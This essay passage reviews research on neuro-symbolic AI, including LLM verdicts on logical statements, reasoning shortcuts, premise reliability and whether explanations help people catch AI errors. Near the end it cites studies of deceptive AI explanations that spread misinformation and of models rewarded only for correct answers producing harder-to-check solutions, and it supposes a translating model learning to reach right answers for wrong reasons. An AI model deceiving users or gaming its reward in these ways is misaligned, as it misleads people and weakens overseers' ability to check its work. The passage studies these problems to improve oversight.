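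The program puts two separate questions to the model: can it verify the statement, and can it refute it? It asks each question several times, takes the majority answer and stores the result so that it can't change halfway through an argument. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | Conflict | True |
| **Cannot verify** | False | Unknown |

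Ordinary logic can't handle conflicting statements, because anything follows from a contradiction. Allen and colleagues use a logic in which a contradiction about Valium does not affect statements about aspirin.

They prove that their reasoning is sound and complete, so it can derive everything that follows from the premises and nothing else. The proof doesn't show that the model's verdicts on basic statements are correct, because the logic's rules would be valid even if a coin toss supplied those verdicts.

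The verdicts in their tests were only moderately accurate. The researchers used 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, one of hard science questions and one of short factual questions. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave a definite verdict on about 59 per cent of the science pairs and 58 per cent of the factual pairs, and their F1 scores on those averaged 0.70 and 0.74. When the models had to call every pair true or false, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.66. Asking twice helped mostly by letting the models decline to judge. Newer models would probably do better.

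The choice of model also changes what a reviewer sees. On the short factual questions, OpenAI's models labelled the same answer both verifiable and refutable 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 20 per cent for Anthropic's. The same rules could therefore produce a trace with many conflicts for one model and few for another.

In such a trace, a reviewer can check each rule and each step, and can see which facts came from the model. But the trace records only the model's verdict on those facts, so it would show that GPT-4o had confirmed that Valium is addictive, without showing the drug label or study that supports this. Allen and colleagues suggest letting the model consult documents, which could give the reviewer a source to check. They also warn that if a model turns the formulas into English before judging them, this could introduce further errors.

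The design is more convincing as a way to check rules that people have written. Allen and colleagues made a small knowledge base about medicines with 28 rules and 200 facts, and deliberately included false rules, such as one that benzodiazepines (drugs such as Valium) are not addictive. The program derived 712 conclusions and asked GPT-4o about each. GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted with 92 statements, including 25 claims that an opioid is not addictive, one for each opioid in the knowledge base. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute that aspirin is safe for the heart, which is reasonable because aspirin helps some patients and causes bleeding in others. The full run took under 13 minutes.

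Using a language model to question a knowledge base is the other half of Lenat and Marcus's proposal that each system should act as devil's advocate for the other. A language model might well have objected to the melted statue, which Cyc's own contradiction tool could not have caught. Because the researchers planted the errors, the example doesn't show how many mistakes the method would miss in a real knowledge base or how often it would question true statements.

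### Right answers from wrong concepts

Training a neural network together with a set of rules can cause another problem. In the exercise that Sinha and colleagues used to compare toolkits, a network recognises two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. Developers often train the network only on whether the final answer was right, without labelling each digit. The network may then learn wrong labels that still produce right answers, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

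A simpler task shows how. The system sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and must say whether they differ. Suppose that the network learns to call every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0:

| Digits in the picture | The network's labels | Answer from the rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Same | Yes |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Different | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Different | Yes |
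| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Same | Yes |

The system gets every answer right, so training does not correct it. The trace accurately records what produced the answer, and the rule is valid, but every premise about the digits is false. The error appears only when someone uses the network for another task, such as adding 0 and 0, where it will answer 2.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) analyses when such shortcuts arise. In one example, a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time. But if engineers add a rule that the car may pass a red light in an emergency, the car could drive at a pedestrian. The researchers found that labelling some concepts for the network, or training it on several tasks at once, can rule out some shortcuts, though not always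 all.

People can catch these errors by comparing the premises with the world. Anyone who sees the picture of a 0 labeled "1" will notice the mistake. This is much harder with a concept like "creditworthy", which nobody can see in a picture. Someone who checks only the final answers, or only whether the steps follow, will miss these errors.

Cyc is less exposed to this problem because people defined its concepts by hand. But the problem could still arise in a joined system if developers rewarded the translating model whenever Cyc reached the right answer. The model might then learn to write CycL that leads to the right answer for the wrong reasons.

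### A hundred premises

The more premises an argument relies on, the less likely it is that all of them are true. If an argument has a hundred independent premises, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent each, the chance is about 90 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, each premise would have to be about 99.95 per cent likely to be true.

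If the steps are valid, the conclusion has at least a 37 per cent chance of being true, because it is true whenever all the premises are. It may also be true when a premise is false. Patient 17 might have had an infection even if the laboratory mixed up the blood sample that Cyc relied on. Cyc may also have a second argument for the same conclusion. With two such arguments that share no premises, the chance that at least one has no false premises is about 60 per cent.

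The chance that a hundred premises all hold also depends on whether they fail independently. Many of Cyc's rules about people assume a healthy adult, so they may all fail together for a patient in a coma. If each premise holds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them hold is 99 per cent when the failures always coincide and zero when they never overlap. If each holds 99.9 per cent of the time, that chance is at least 90 per cent, however the failures are related.

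The calculation also shows how much a reviewer could help. If each premise is 99 per cent likely to be true, an argument with 100 premises contains one false premise on average. Suppose a reviewer reads them all, catches nine out of ten false ones and never rejects a true one. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the chance that every premise is true rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. It stays at 37 per cent if the reviewer accepts every premise without checking.

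### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The evidence from medicine is not encouraging. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from short case descriptions. Alone, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A deliberately biased AI model, which tended for instance to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The highlighting should have alerted them, because it often marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. However, a highlighted X-ray contains no argument, so it is a much poorer explanation than a Cyc trace.

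Explanations in words can also increase trust in wrong answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI did no better with explanations than when it gave only its answer and its confidence.

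Explanations do seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people, mostly on solving mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was easy, an explanation such as a highlighted route made little difference. When the maze was hard, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers, because following the route was much less work than solving the maze. By this reasoning, a five-step justification from the clinic's system should help, since checking two records is much easier than searching a database, but a hundred-step argument may not.

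The results for written proofs are similar. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024) trained a language model on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow. OpenAI, where they did the work, reported that people checking these solutions under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes. When the researchers also rewarded the model for solutions that a smaller model could check, people judged them more accurately.

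*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) is closer to Cyc because its explanations came from logical rules. A program learned rules for playing simple two-person games, and people then learned to play with or without explanations based on those rules. Explanations from simple rules helped people play better than those who had learned by themselves. Explanations from overly complex rules made them play worse, even though the rules were correct. The study measured how well people learned rather than how well they caught errors.

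Valid logic might even make a false claim more persuasive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with an AI's verdict on whether each was true. False verdicts misled people more when they came with a deceptive explanation, but people found an explanation less credible if it did not logically support the verdict. A Cyc argument with a false premise would not have that flaw to alert readers, because its steps would still be valid. Since a program has already checked the steps, a reviewer's time is better spent on the premises. A display that put the least certain premises first, with their sources, would probably help a doctor more than one that printed the trace in order.
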